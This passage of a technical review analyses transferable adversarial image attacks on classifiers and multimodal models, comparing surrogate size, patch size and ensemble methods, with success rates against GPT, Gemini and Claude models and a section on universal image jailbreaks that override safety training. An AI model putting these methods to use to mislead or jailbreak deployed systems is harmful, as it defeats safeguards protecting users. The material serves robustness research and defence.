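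The larger models' small advantage may not come from their size. Liu and colleagues suggest that recently released open models are becoming more robust, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro resisted about as well as Llama and Pixtral. With 100 images, the 6-point gap between DeepSeek-VL and Llama for a cat at 8/255 could easily be chance. The three open models also have different encoders, so comparing them cannot separate the effect of the encoder from that of the language model.

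The counting rule is generous because it accepts any description that mentions the object, even if the description also mentions noise or the object was already in the photograph. A stricter measure, which rejects descriptions that mention poor image quality or tampering, gave rates about 10% lower at 8/255. Success also rose as Liu and colleagues added encoders, so the table's results for a large set are little evidence of how well a single small encoder would work.

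In a separate test, Liu and colleagues used ordinary image classifiers as surrogates to attack three small multimodal models. Phi-3-vision, which has about 4 billion parameters, resisted better than LLaVA-1.5 7B and DeepSeek-VL 7B. The researchers take this as a sign that the link between size and robustness found in classifiers may not hold for multimodal models, though three models are too few to establish a trend. The result also complicates the shared-encoder explanation, because Phi-3-vision and LLaVA both use the CLIP ViT-L/14 design. Phi-3-vision may have been harder to fool because the two models prepare images differently or because later training changed their encoders in different ways.

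### Encoder size and patch size

The simplest test of encoder size is to build the same attack on one encoder at a time. Li and colleagues did this with an older attack that matches whole images. The attack succeeded on 0 to 2% of images against GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet when built on ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16 or ViT-g/14, which has about 1 billion parameters. The twelvefold difference in encoder size had no visible effect, but the success rates were too low to reveal one.

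M-Attack uses these same three encoders together, so an effect is still possible. Li and colleagues removed one encoder at a time and measured attack success again, using 100 images and a perturbation budget of 16/255.

| Surrogates | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 95% | 78% | 26% |
| Without ViT-B/32 (88 million) | 91% | 81% | 3% |
| Without ViT-B/16 (86 million) | 85% | 76% | 17% |
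| Without ViT-g/14 (1 billion) | 66% | 39% | 17% |

Removing the largest encoder weakened the attack on GPT-4o and Gemini far more than removing any other. This encoder also has the smallest patches, and Li and colleagues attribute its value to them, so the result may not mean that larger surrogates are better. They argue that small patches produce finer detail in the perturbation, while large patches preserve the overall structure, which seemed to affect Claude more.

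Zhao and colleagues separate patch size from parameter count more clearly. They ran M-Attack-V2 with pairs of encoders that have the same patch size. One pair comes from DINOv2, a family of encoders that Meta trained on images without captions. The parameter counts are approximate totals for both encoders in a pair.

| Pair of surrogates | Parameters | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
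|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 small and base, 14-pixel patches | 110 million | 91% | 81% | 5% |
| Two CLIP encoders, 14-pixel patches | over 2 billion | 94% | 92% | 6% |
| Two CLIP encoders, 16-pixel patches | 170 million | 96% | 91% | 16% |
| Two CLIP encoders, 32-pixel patches | 180 million | 79% | 59% | 70% |

The first two pairs differ almost twentyfold in size and also in training, yet their success rates are within 3 points of each other on GPT-4o and 1 point on Claude. The larger pair had a clear lead only on Gemini. The last two pairs have almost the same number of parameters, but 32-pixel patches raised success on Claude from 16% to 70% and lowered it on Gemini from 91% to 59%. The best patch size depends on the target, perhaps because attacks transfer better when the surrogate and target encoders divide images in a similar way, but Anthropic and Google have not published their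 encoders.

Zhao and colleagues also measured transfer from one encoder to another, with no language model involved, using ten encoders and 1,000 images. The score for each pair appears to be the cosine similarity between the altered image and the goal image in the second encoder. Unrelated pictures have higher similarity in some encoders than in others, so only scores for the same target are comparable.

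DINOv2 offers the cleanest comparison, because its small, base and large versions, with about 22, 87 and 304 million parameters, have the same patch size. The small surrogate's average score over the seven encoders from other families was 0.36, compared with 0.35 for the base surrogate and 0.31 for the large one. The small surrogate beat the large one on six of the seven targets. This matches the ImageNet results of Wu and colleagues, where the smaller of two networks was usually the better surrogate for networks of other designs.

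Within the DINOv2 family, attacks also seem to transfer better when the surrogate is closer in size to the target. Attacks on the large model scored 0.51 when made with the base model and 0.38 when made with the small one. Attacks on the small model scored 0.33 when made with the base model and 0.12 when made with the large one.

The CLIP encoders show no consistent trend with size. Among those from OpenAI, the largest was the worst surrogate, averaging 0.27 on encoders from other sources, against 0.32 and 0.33 for the two base-size encoders. Among those trained on LAION, a public collection of captioned images, the largest was slightly better, at 0.38 against 0.36 for both others, but it also had the smallest patches. Because patch width varies along with size, these comparisons don't isolate the effect of size.

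A shared patch width helped most when the target had 32-pixel patches. Attacks on one such CLIP encoder scored 0.58 when the surrogate was the other 32-pixel CLIP encoder, which was trained on different data, and at most 0.39 when the surrogate had smaller patches. For a target with 16-pixel patches, surrogates of all three patch widths could do almost equally well (0.53 to 0.57).

None of these experiments varied the input resolution on its own. Liu and colleagues and Li and colleagues resized their photographs to 224 by 224 pixels, while some targets, such as Qwen2.5-VL and Kimi-VL, read images at their original resolution. Processing an image before it reaches the encoder can also weaken an attack. When Zhao and colleagues compressed the altered images as JPEG files, the attack's success rate on Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 97% to 82%, though it hardly changed on GPT-4o. Passing the images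 through a strong diffusion-based purifier, which largely redraws them, cut the success rate to 8% or less on all three models tested.

### Newer targets and reasoning models

The same encoders also work as surrogates for models from 2026, with uneven results. Zhao and colleagues used four CLIP encoders to build adversarial images with a perturbation budget of 16/255. With M-Attack-V2, the success rates over 1,000 images were 53% on GPT-6 Astra, 52% on GPT-6.1 Sol, 61% on GPT-6 Luna, 88% on Gemini 3.8 Flash and 97% on Grok 4.7. The success rate was also 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5, which they tested on only 100 images. At a budget of 4/255, no attack had a success rate above 20% on any of the three GPT-6 models.

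The single-encoder attack that matches whole images still succeeded on at most 5% of images against each of these newer targets, so attackers need several encoders or a better way of matching.

Newer models are not always harder to fool. M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 99% of images against GPT-4o and 67% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Since then, OpenAI's models have become more resistant and Anthropic's less resistant. The comparison is rough because Zhao and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge the older results and GPT-6.1 Sol to judge the newer ones. Repeated measurements can also differ. Their paper reports success rates against GPT-6 Luna of 76% in one table and 58% in another, both at the same budget and over 100 images.

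The judge scores, from 0 to 1, how similar the target's description of the altered photograph is to its description of the goal image. Any score above 0.3 counts as a success, although the judge's instructions describe scores just above 0.3 as related but not highly similar. On 1,000 images, M-Attack's success rate on GPT-4o was 87% at a threshold of 0.3, 40% at 0.7 and 6% at 0.9. A second measure checks whether the description of the altered photograph contains keywords that people assigned to the goal image. With M-Attack-V2, GPT-6 Astra's descriptions contained all of the keywords for only 20% of images.

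Reasoning models offer another test of the shared-encoder explanation. Reasoning happens after the encoder has processed the image, so it should help little if the attack has already fooled the encoder. Li and colleagues found that attacks on Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded 37% of the time without extended thinking and 35% with it. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the rates were 78% without reasoning and 81% with it. Li and colleagues suggest that the reasoning and ordinary versions of a model have similar vision components.

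Zhao and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of a single model, GPT-5. M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 100% of images at low effort, 96% at medium and 99% at high. It also succeeded on 98% of images against OpenAI's o3, which can reason about images as well as text. In some cases o3 detected suspicious marks in the picture and still described the content the attacker intended. By contrast, Panfilov and colleagues found reasoning models much harder to jailbreak with readable prompts. Longer reasoning lets a model reconsider a request, but it doesn't correct the model's reading of the picture if every later step starts from the same misleading vectors.

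### Images that control the answer

A universal image jailbreak is a single image that makes a model comply with many different harmful requests. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer et al., 2024), a large study of these images, found that they mostly fail to transfer, even though attacks on image classifiers and text-only language models often do.

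Attacks partially transferred only between nearly identical models. When two models started from the same weights, an image built to attack one sometimes worked on the other, even if the other had been trained for longer or on additional data. Transfer failed when one model was trained in one stage and the other in two, where the connector between encoder and language model is usually trained first and the language model is included later. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that how image information enters the language model plays a critical part in transfer.

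The two kinds of attack depend on different behavior in the target. Misdescription relies on the target working normally. It moves the image's embedding close to one that any good encoder produces for real pictures of a cat, and any competent language model has learned to turn that embedding into the word "cat". In the notation used earlier, the attack needs $f_T(x+\delta)$ to be close to $f_T(x_{\text{goal}})$, and $h$ then produces the goal description whatever its size.

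A jailbreak attack can't simply aim for the vectors of an ordinary picture, because ordinary pictures don't make a model abandon its safety training. The attacker searches for vectors that push one particular language model, through one particular connector, towards a harmful answer. The image transfers only if the target's encoder produces similar vectors, its connector passes them on in a similar way, and its language model responds to them similarly. The surrogate therefore has to resemble the whole target, so the size of the language model could matter here, although it hardly matters for attacks that make a model misdescribe an image.

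Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that attacks also transfer poorly because the attacker has too much freedom. Every pixel value is adjustable, so many different images can produce the desired answer on the surrogate, and most of them may depend on its quirks. Attacking several models at once rules out some of these images, but they doubt that it rules out enough. They think attackers may need extra constraints on the image or a different optimisation method.

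*Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) supports this diagnosis. It attributes the earlier failures to the usual training loss, whose spiky surface leads the image to overfit the surrogate. Its attack restricts which images the search may produce, rewards answers for their meaning instead of their exact wording, and uses a loss based on the model's attention. The paper reports that these changes smooth the loss surface and greatly improve transfer. If so, the failures that Schaeffer and colleagues found were due at least partly to the methods of 2024, and defenders can't rely on them to last.

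## Using many surrogates: number, size and diversity

An attacker can use several surrogates at once, called a surrogate ensemble, and search for a single altered input that fools all of them. Liu and colleagues, for example, used twelve image encoders against multimodal models. Adding a surrogate usually changes the ensemble's total size and mix of designs as well as the number of models, so experiments on ensembles can fail to separate these effects.

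### Combining the surrogates

For a targeted attack on $T$ surrogates $f_1, \dots, f_T$, Liu and colleagues minimise the average loss for the chosen class $t$:

$$\min_{x'} \; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} J\big(f_i(x'), t\big) \quad \text{with no pixel changed by more than } \epsilon$$

In an untargeted attack, the attacker maximises the average loss for the correct label instead.

The attacker can also average the surrogates' outputs and compute one loss from the result, as Wu and colleagues do. In *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, Cai, Song and colleagues (2022) compared averaging the losses, the probabilities and the logits (the raw scores that a classifier converts into probabilities), and found that averaging the losses worked best.

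An example suggests why. Suppose one surrogate gives the chosen class a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.001. The average probability is 0.45, which corresponds to a loss of only 0.8, so the attack looks nearly finished. Averaging the two losses instead gives 3.5, and almost all of it comes from the second surrogate, which the attack has not yet fooled.

Averaging the gradients gives the same result as averaging the losses, unless the attacker rescales each gradient first. Rescaling could matter when the surrogates differ in size. If wider networks have smaller input gradients, as Sun and colleagues found, the narrow networks in a mixed ensemble will dominate a plain average.

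### Surrogates as training data

An ensemble attack adjusts an image's pixels to fool a set of surrogates, much as training adjusts a model's weights to fit a sample of data. The target is like a new example that was not in the training data. An image that fools only its surrogates has overfitted, and adding surrogates should help for the same reason that adding training data does.

In the simple model, a network's gradient has a shared part of length $c$ and a peculiar part of length $n$. Averaging gradients over several networks reduces the peculiar part, as averaging over noisy copies of an image does, but it also reduces peculiarities that a single network's gradient has on every copy. If the peculiar parts of $T$ networks are unrelated, the average gradient's alignment with the shared direction is $c/\sqrt{c^2+n^2/T}$. For the hypothetical large surrogate, this alignment rises from 0.48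 with one network to 0.74 with four, 0.91 with 16 and 0.98 with 64.

Liu and colleagues prove a related result about the loss, assuming that the surrogates are independent draws from the same collection of models as the targets. The ideal image has the lowest average loss over the whole collection, and the attacker finds the image with the lowest average loss over the $T$ surrogates. By the central limit theorem, the surrogates' average gradient at the ideal image has a random error proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$, which shifts the attacker's image from the ideal one by a distance also proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$. Near its minimum, the loss rises with the square of this distance, so the excess loss of the attacker's image over the ideal one shrinks as $1/T$.

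For the usual classification loss, they estimate the excess as about $D/2T$, where $D$ is the number of input values. This estimate is too large to describe ensembles of practical size. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, it is about 1,180 with 64 surrogates, while the losses they measured were between 0 and 10. It falls below 10 only with more than 7,500 surrogates.

The proof also assumes that the gradient is zero at the best image. But with a perturbation budget, many pixels may end up at the limit, where changing them further would still lower the loss. Liu and colleagues treat the theorem as a sign that the attack converges, and say that it is not directly related to their measurements.

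### Up to 64 classifiers

They built targeted attacks on ensembles of between one and 64 ImageNet classifiers, picked at random from a pool of 64 public models. The attacks altered 100 images towards each of the same five classes as in their multimodal tests, with a budget of 8/255 and 40 steps. The seven targets included Swin, ConvNeXt and ResNeXt models. The success rate covers all attacked images, including any that failed to fool the surrogates, and roughly follows

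$$\text{success rate} = \alpha \log T + C$$

Here $C$ is the success rate with a single surrogate and $\alpha$ determines how much each doubling of the ensemble adds. As an invented example, suppose an attack succeeds 5% of the time with one surrogate and each doubling adds 8 percentage points. The attack then succeeds 13% of the time with two surrogates, 45% with 32 and 53% with 64, so the last 32 surrogates add as much as the second one did. Reaching 90% would take about 1,600 surrogates.

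According to Liu and colleagues, $\alpha$ depends only on the target's architecture for a fixed chosen class, while $C$ also depends on other settings. If a target's size counts as one of those settings, a larger version of the same network would lower the whole line without changing its slope. In the example, the attacker would need twice as many surrogates for a target that is 8 points harder to fool. Seven targets from a few families are too few to confirm this.

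The formula describes only a middle range. It must fail near 100%, since in the example it gives success rates above 100% beyond about 3,800 surrogates. For untargeted attacks, Liu and colleagues had to cut the perturbation budget to 2/255 to see the trend, because success otherwise quickly reached its maximum. An S-shaped curve, like the one Panfilov and colleagues fitted for jailbreaks, could look straight over the same range.

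The fit is also looser than the name "scaling law" suggests. The mean squared errors for the five classes, averaged over the targets, are between 0.0023 and 0.0040, so the line typically misses the measured rate by 5 or 6 points. With 100 images, chance alone gives a standard error of about 5 points for a success rate near 50%. Liu and colleagues add that results vary greatly for small ensembles because they depend so much on which models are included.

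The 64 surrogates were also not independent. Of these, 31 come from five families (RegNet, VGG, EfficientNet, ResNet and ViT), and nearly all were trained on the same ImageNet photographs. Correlation makes averaging less effective at reducing noise. If the model-specific parts of any two surrogates' gradients had a correlation of 0.1, averaging all 64 would reduce the noise only as much as averaging about nine independent ones.

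The theorem also implies a different curve from the fitted line. Under the theorem, each doubling of the number of surrogates halves the remaining excess loss, so going from 32 to 64 removes only 1/64 of the excess loss left with a single surrogate. Liu and colleagues fit straight lines to the target's loss against $\log T$, so each doubling lowers the loss by the same amount. They call this an exponential decrease, but a loss that fell exponentially with $T$ would level off after a few doublings.

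More surrogates also helped against defended targets, although every surrogate had ordinary training. Attack success rose by more than 20% against two adversarially trained models, by more than 30% against a diffusion-based purifier, and by more than 70% against another defence that removes noise from images. These gains appear to be in percentage points.

### When surrogates' gradients cancel

The straight-line trend did not appear with every attack. Liu and colleagues ran MI-FGSM, a gradient-sign attack with momentum, on ensembles of up to 30 surrogates. After ten steps, the averaged gradient shrank towards zero as the ensemble grew. They call this gradient conflict, and suspect that the gradients of normally trained networks point in almost random directions and cancel out. The average of 30 unrelated gradients of length 1 has a length of about 0.18.

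A small gradient alone should not stop this attack, because MI-FGSM rescales the gradient and then uses only its signs. An ensemble is also meant to cancel the parts of the gradient that are specific to each surrogate. The damage may come from pixels where the surrogates' gradients almost completely cancel. The small remaining gradient then determines the sign, which can flip between steps and move the pixel back and forth.

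One remedy is the common weakness method of Chen and colleagues, which looks for an image close to each surrogate's best attack, in a region where the surrogates' losses are flat. The version that Liu and colleagues use goes through the surrogates one at a time within each step. For each surrogate, it rescales the gradient to a fixed length and makes a small move. It then uses the signs of the combined movement to take the actual step. This prevents surrogates with large gradients from dominating.

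Only attacks designed to handle the conflict followed the straight line. MI-FGSM also improved as the ensemble grew, but it did worse. Changing the algorithm can raise success as much as adding surrogates. When Liu and colleagues added random changes to the image's frequencies to the common weakness method, average success over three targets and two classes rose from 53% to 67%. In the invented example, the same gain would take almost two doublings of the ensemble.

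### A theory of diversity and complexity

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, ask which surrogates an attacker should combine. They define an image's transferability error as the gap between its average loss over all possible models and the highest average loss that any image within the budget could reach. A lower error means a more transferable attack. With a squared loss, the average loss of an attacked image $x'$ with label $y$ splits into two parts:

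$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x')-y)^2\big] = \big(\bar f(x')-y\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}\big(f(x')\big)$$

Here $\bar f$ is the models' average output. Yao and colleagues call the squared term vulnerability and the variance diversity, and conclude that an attacker should choose surrogates that are both strong and diverse. This advice does not follow directly from the formula, because the variance is taken over all possible models, including the targets, so the attacker can change it only by changing the image.

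A higher average loss also does not always mean that the image fools more models. Suppose the correct label is 1 and a model is wrong when its output is negative. An attacked image that makes every model output −0.4 fools them all, and its average loss is 1.96. An image that makes half the models output −1 and the other half output 1 fools only half, but its average loss is 2. By this definition, the second image transfers slightly better.

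Yao and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the transferability error. It has one term for the surrogates' complexity and another for their number and how much they depend on each other. For networks with $l$ layers, the complexity $R$ satisfies

$$R \le \frac{\big(\sqrt{2l\log 2}+1\big)\,B\,W}{\sqrt{T}}$$

where $B$ is the largest length of an input and $W$ multiplies together, layer by layer, the largest weight norm of any surrogate. The number of parameters does not appear. Weight decay lowers $W$, so the formula favours regularised surrogates, which agrees with Demontis and colleagues, but it does not directly favour small ones. If $W$ doubles, the attacker needs four times as many surrogates to keep the same limit.

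The limit on the error is $4R$ plus

$$\sqrt{\frac{18\gamma\beta^2}{T}\,\log\frac{2^{2+1/\gamma}\,H^{1/\alpha}}{\delta}}$$

where $\beta$ is the largest possible loss and $\delta$ is the probability that the limit fails. $H$ measures how strongly the surrogates depend on one another, and equals 1 if they are independent. The number $\alpha$, unrelated to the slope in the scaling law, can be any value above 1, and $\gamma$ is $\alpha/(\alpha-1)$.

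The error can never exceed $\beta$, so the limit is informative only when it is below $\beta$. Even with independent surrogates of zero complexity and $\delta$ at 5%, this takes more than 91 surrogates. The theory can suggest which changes should help, but it gives no guarantee for the ensembles tested in these papers.

Simplicity and diversity may also conflict. Yao and colleagues point out that very simple surrogates may resemble one another, and that a more varied set may need more complex members. They advise reducing complexity mainly when the attack overfits.

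Their experiments used 54 small networks, combining six designs, three ways of transforming the training images and three strengths of weight decay. The designs were fully connected and convolutional networks with one to three layers before the final one. The target was a ResNet-18. As they increased the ensemble to as many as 18 networks, attack success kept rising on the two MNIST-style datasets and on CIFAR-10. But they added the fully connected networks first, then the convolutional ones. ResNet-18 is also convolutional, so some of the later gain may be due to similar design rather than the number of networks.

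The experiments also give little support to diversity as Yao and colleagues define it. The variance was about a tenth of the loss term during the attacks, and about a hundredth on CIFAR-10 when they varied the number of surrogates, so differences in variance could hardly affect the total.

### Number against design

Wu and colleagues tested small ensembles of published ImageNet classifiers. The next table gives the success of targeted attacks at a budget of 20/255. An attack counts as successful if the chosen label is among the target's five most likely answers, whether or not the attack fooled the surrogates.

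| Surrogates | ResNet-152 | ResNet-50 | VGG-13 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101, DenseNet-121 | 28.1% | 26.2% | 7.7% | 8.1% |
| ResNet-18, ResNet-34, ResNet-101, DenseNet-121 | 50.4% | 54.7% | 23.2% | 28.1% |
| VGG-11, VGG-13, ResNet-18, ResNet-34, DenseNet-121 | 24.3% | 36.9% | – | 62.2% |

Adding the two smallest ResNets to the pair in the first row about tripled its success on the VGG networks. The small networks may have helped because they are good surrogates for VGGs, as ResNet-18 alone also beat ResNet-101 against them. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from this and how much from using four surrogates instead of two.

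A larger ensemble was not always better. The five surrogates in the last row did worse against both ResNets than the four in the row above, probably because they include two VGG networks in place of ResNet-101.

A more varied ensemble also did worse in untargeted attacks at 15/255, where an attack succeeds if the correct label drops out of the target's top five answers. An ensemble of ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and ResNet-101 succeeded against DenseNet-121 on 43.0% of images, compared with 26.5% for the more varied ensemble of ResNet-34, VGG-16 and AlexNet. Averaging over noisy copies of the image as well as over the surrogates raised these rates to 75.5% and 65.2%, so noisy gradients caused part of the gap.

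Naseer and colleagues tested ensembles drawn from a single family, training their generator first on one network, then on four of the same design but different depths. The table shows how often each target predicted the attacker's label, averaged over ten classes and all attacked images, at a budget of 16/255.

| Surrogates | VGG-19 | DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 | Wide ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
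| VGG-19 | – | 45.8% | 45.9% | 32.6% |
| Four VGGs | – | 71.4% | 71.7% | 48.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 58.9% | – | 68.7% | 56.8% |
| Four DenseNets | 77.0% | – | 88.8% | 81.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 78.2% | 81.6% | – | 78.3% |
| Four ResNets | 90.4% | 94.4% | – | 92.6% |

The VGG rows are the best evidence that using more surrogates helps in itself, because the four networks are almost the same size. Adding the other three VGGs to VGG-19 raised success by 15 to 26 points. Some of that gain would be explained if the other three are better surrogates than VGG-19 even on their own, which they might be.

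Naseer and colleagues think that networks in the same family still pick up different cues. When they trained a generator to produce snowmobiles, the patterns it learned from DenseNet-121 emphasised the machine's blades, while those from DenseNet-169 emphasised pine trees in the background. A generator trained on both has to use patterns that are less specific to either network.

They say that combining surrogates strengthened the attack for every class, but against a VGG-16, using the four ResNets lowered success for the French bulldog slightly, from 63.7% to 63.3%. Success for the grey owl rose from 56.7% to 85.1%. The gain was also small in absolute terms against adversarially trained networks. Success rose from 4.6% to 14.2% against a ResNet-50 trained with a budget of 0.5/255, and from 0.6% to 1.2% against one trained with a budget of 1/255.

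### Choosing weights with queries

Cai and colleagues tested ensembles of four, ten and 20 classifiers, also with targeted attacks at 16/255. Their method starts by weighting all surrogates equally. If the attack fails, the method changes one weight at a time, builds a new image, and sends it to the target to see whether the target's loss falls. Only the first attempt is a pure transfer attack, since every later one uses the target's outputs.

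With 20 equally weighted surrogates, the first attempt fooled VGG-19 on 54% of images. Reweighting the surrogates raised this to 96% within 50 queries. Equal weights are therefore often far from the best ones for a particular target.

Success increased with the size of the ensemble, but Cai and colleagues built the larger sets by adding models to a fixed list. The first four were VGG-16, ResNet-18, SqueezeNet and GoogLeNet, while DenseNet-161 and ResNeXt-101 first appeared in the set of ten. Two of the three targets were DenseNet-121 and ResNeXt-50. The larger ensembles may have done better against these two because they included a model closely related to each.

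Another of their tests shows how much the mix of designs matters. Using VGG-19 as a stand-in for the target, they generated a series of images from the 20 surrogates and tried them in order on six other classifiers. The attack eventually succeeded for almost every image against five of the six, including ConvNeXt-Base, which is larger than the ConvNeXt-Small among the surrogates. Success against the sixth, the vision transformer ViT-L/16, rose from 18% to 63% over the series, and only one of the 20 surrogates was a vision transformer.

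For language models, the target's safety training can matter more than the choice of surrogates. Meade and colleagues found this when they tried 21 sets of surrogates against the official Llama 2 chat model.

### Many small surrogates or one large one

An attacker with limited computing power has to choose between a few large surrogates and many small ones. Each step of an attack needs a gradient from every surrogate, so the total computation is roughly the sum of the computation for each one. Cai and colleagues needed about 2.4 seconds per image for four surrogates, 9.6 seconds for ten and 18 seconds for 20 on one graphics card. ResNet-152 takes about six times as much computation per image as ResNet-18, so with the same computation an attacker could instead use six ResNet-18 models trained from different starting weights.

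In the simple model, four of the hypothetical small surrogates reach the same alignment as one medium surrogate, 0.71, if their peculiar parts are unrelated. The attacker should then prefer the small ones if each takes less than a quarter of the resources that the medium one needs. But if their peculiar parts have a correlation of 0.3, alignment cannot exceed 0.67, no matter how many small surrogates the attacker adds.

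None of these ensemble experiments varied the number and size of surrogates while holding total computing power constant. Liu and colleagues chose models at random, and Yao and colleagues did not compare their many small networks with a single large one. Naseer and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison of one small surrogate, DenseNet-121, with four large VGG networks, which together have more than 60 times as many parameters. The DenseNet did 3 points worse than the VGG networks against ResNet-50, but 6 points better against ResNet-152 and 9 points better against the wide ResNet. This advantage may come from the skip connections that DenseNets share with ResNets.

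Copies of one small network are useful together only if retraining makes them different enough. Most of Katzir and Elovici's attacks failed to transfer between copies of VGG-19, although those attacks barely crossed the surrogate's decision boundary. Copies that differ this much could still give an attack new information, and small networks take little compute to retrain.
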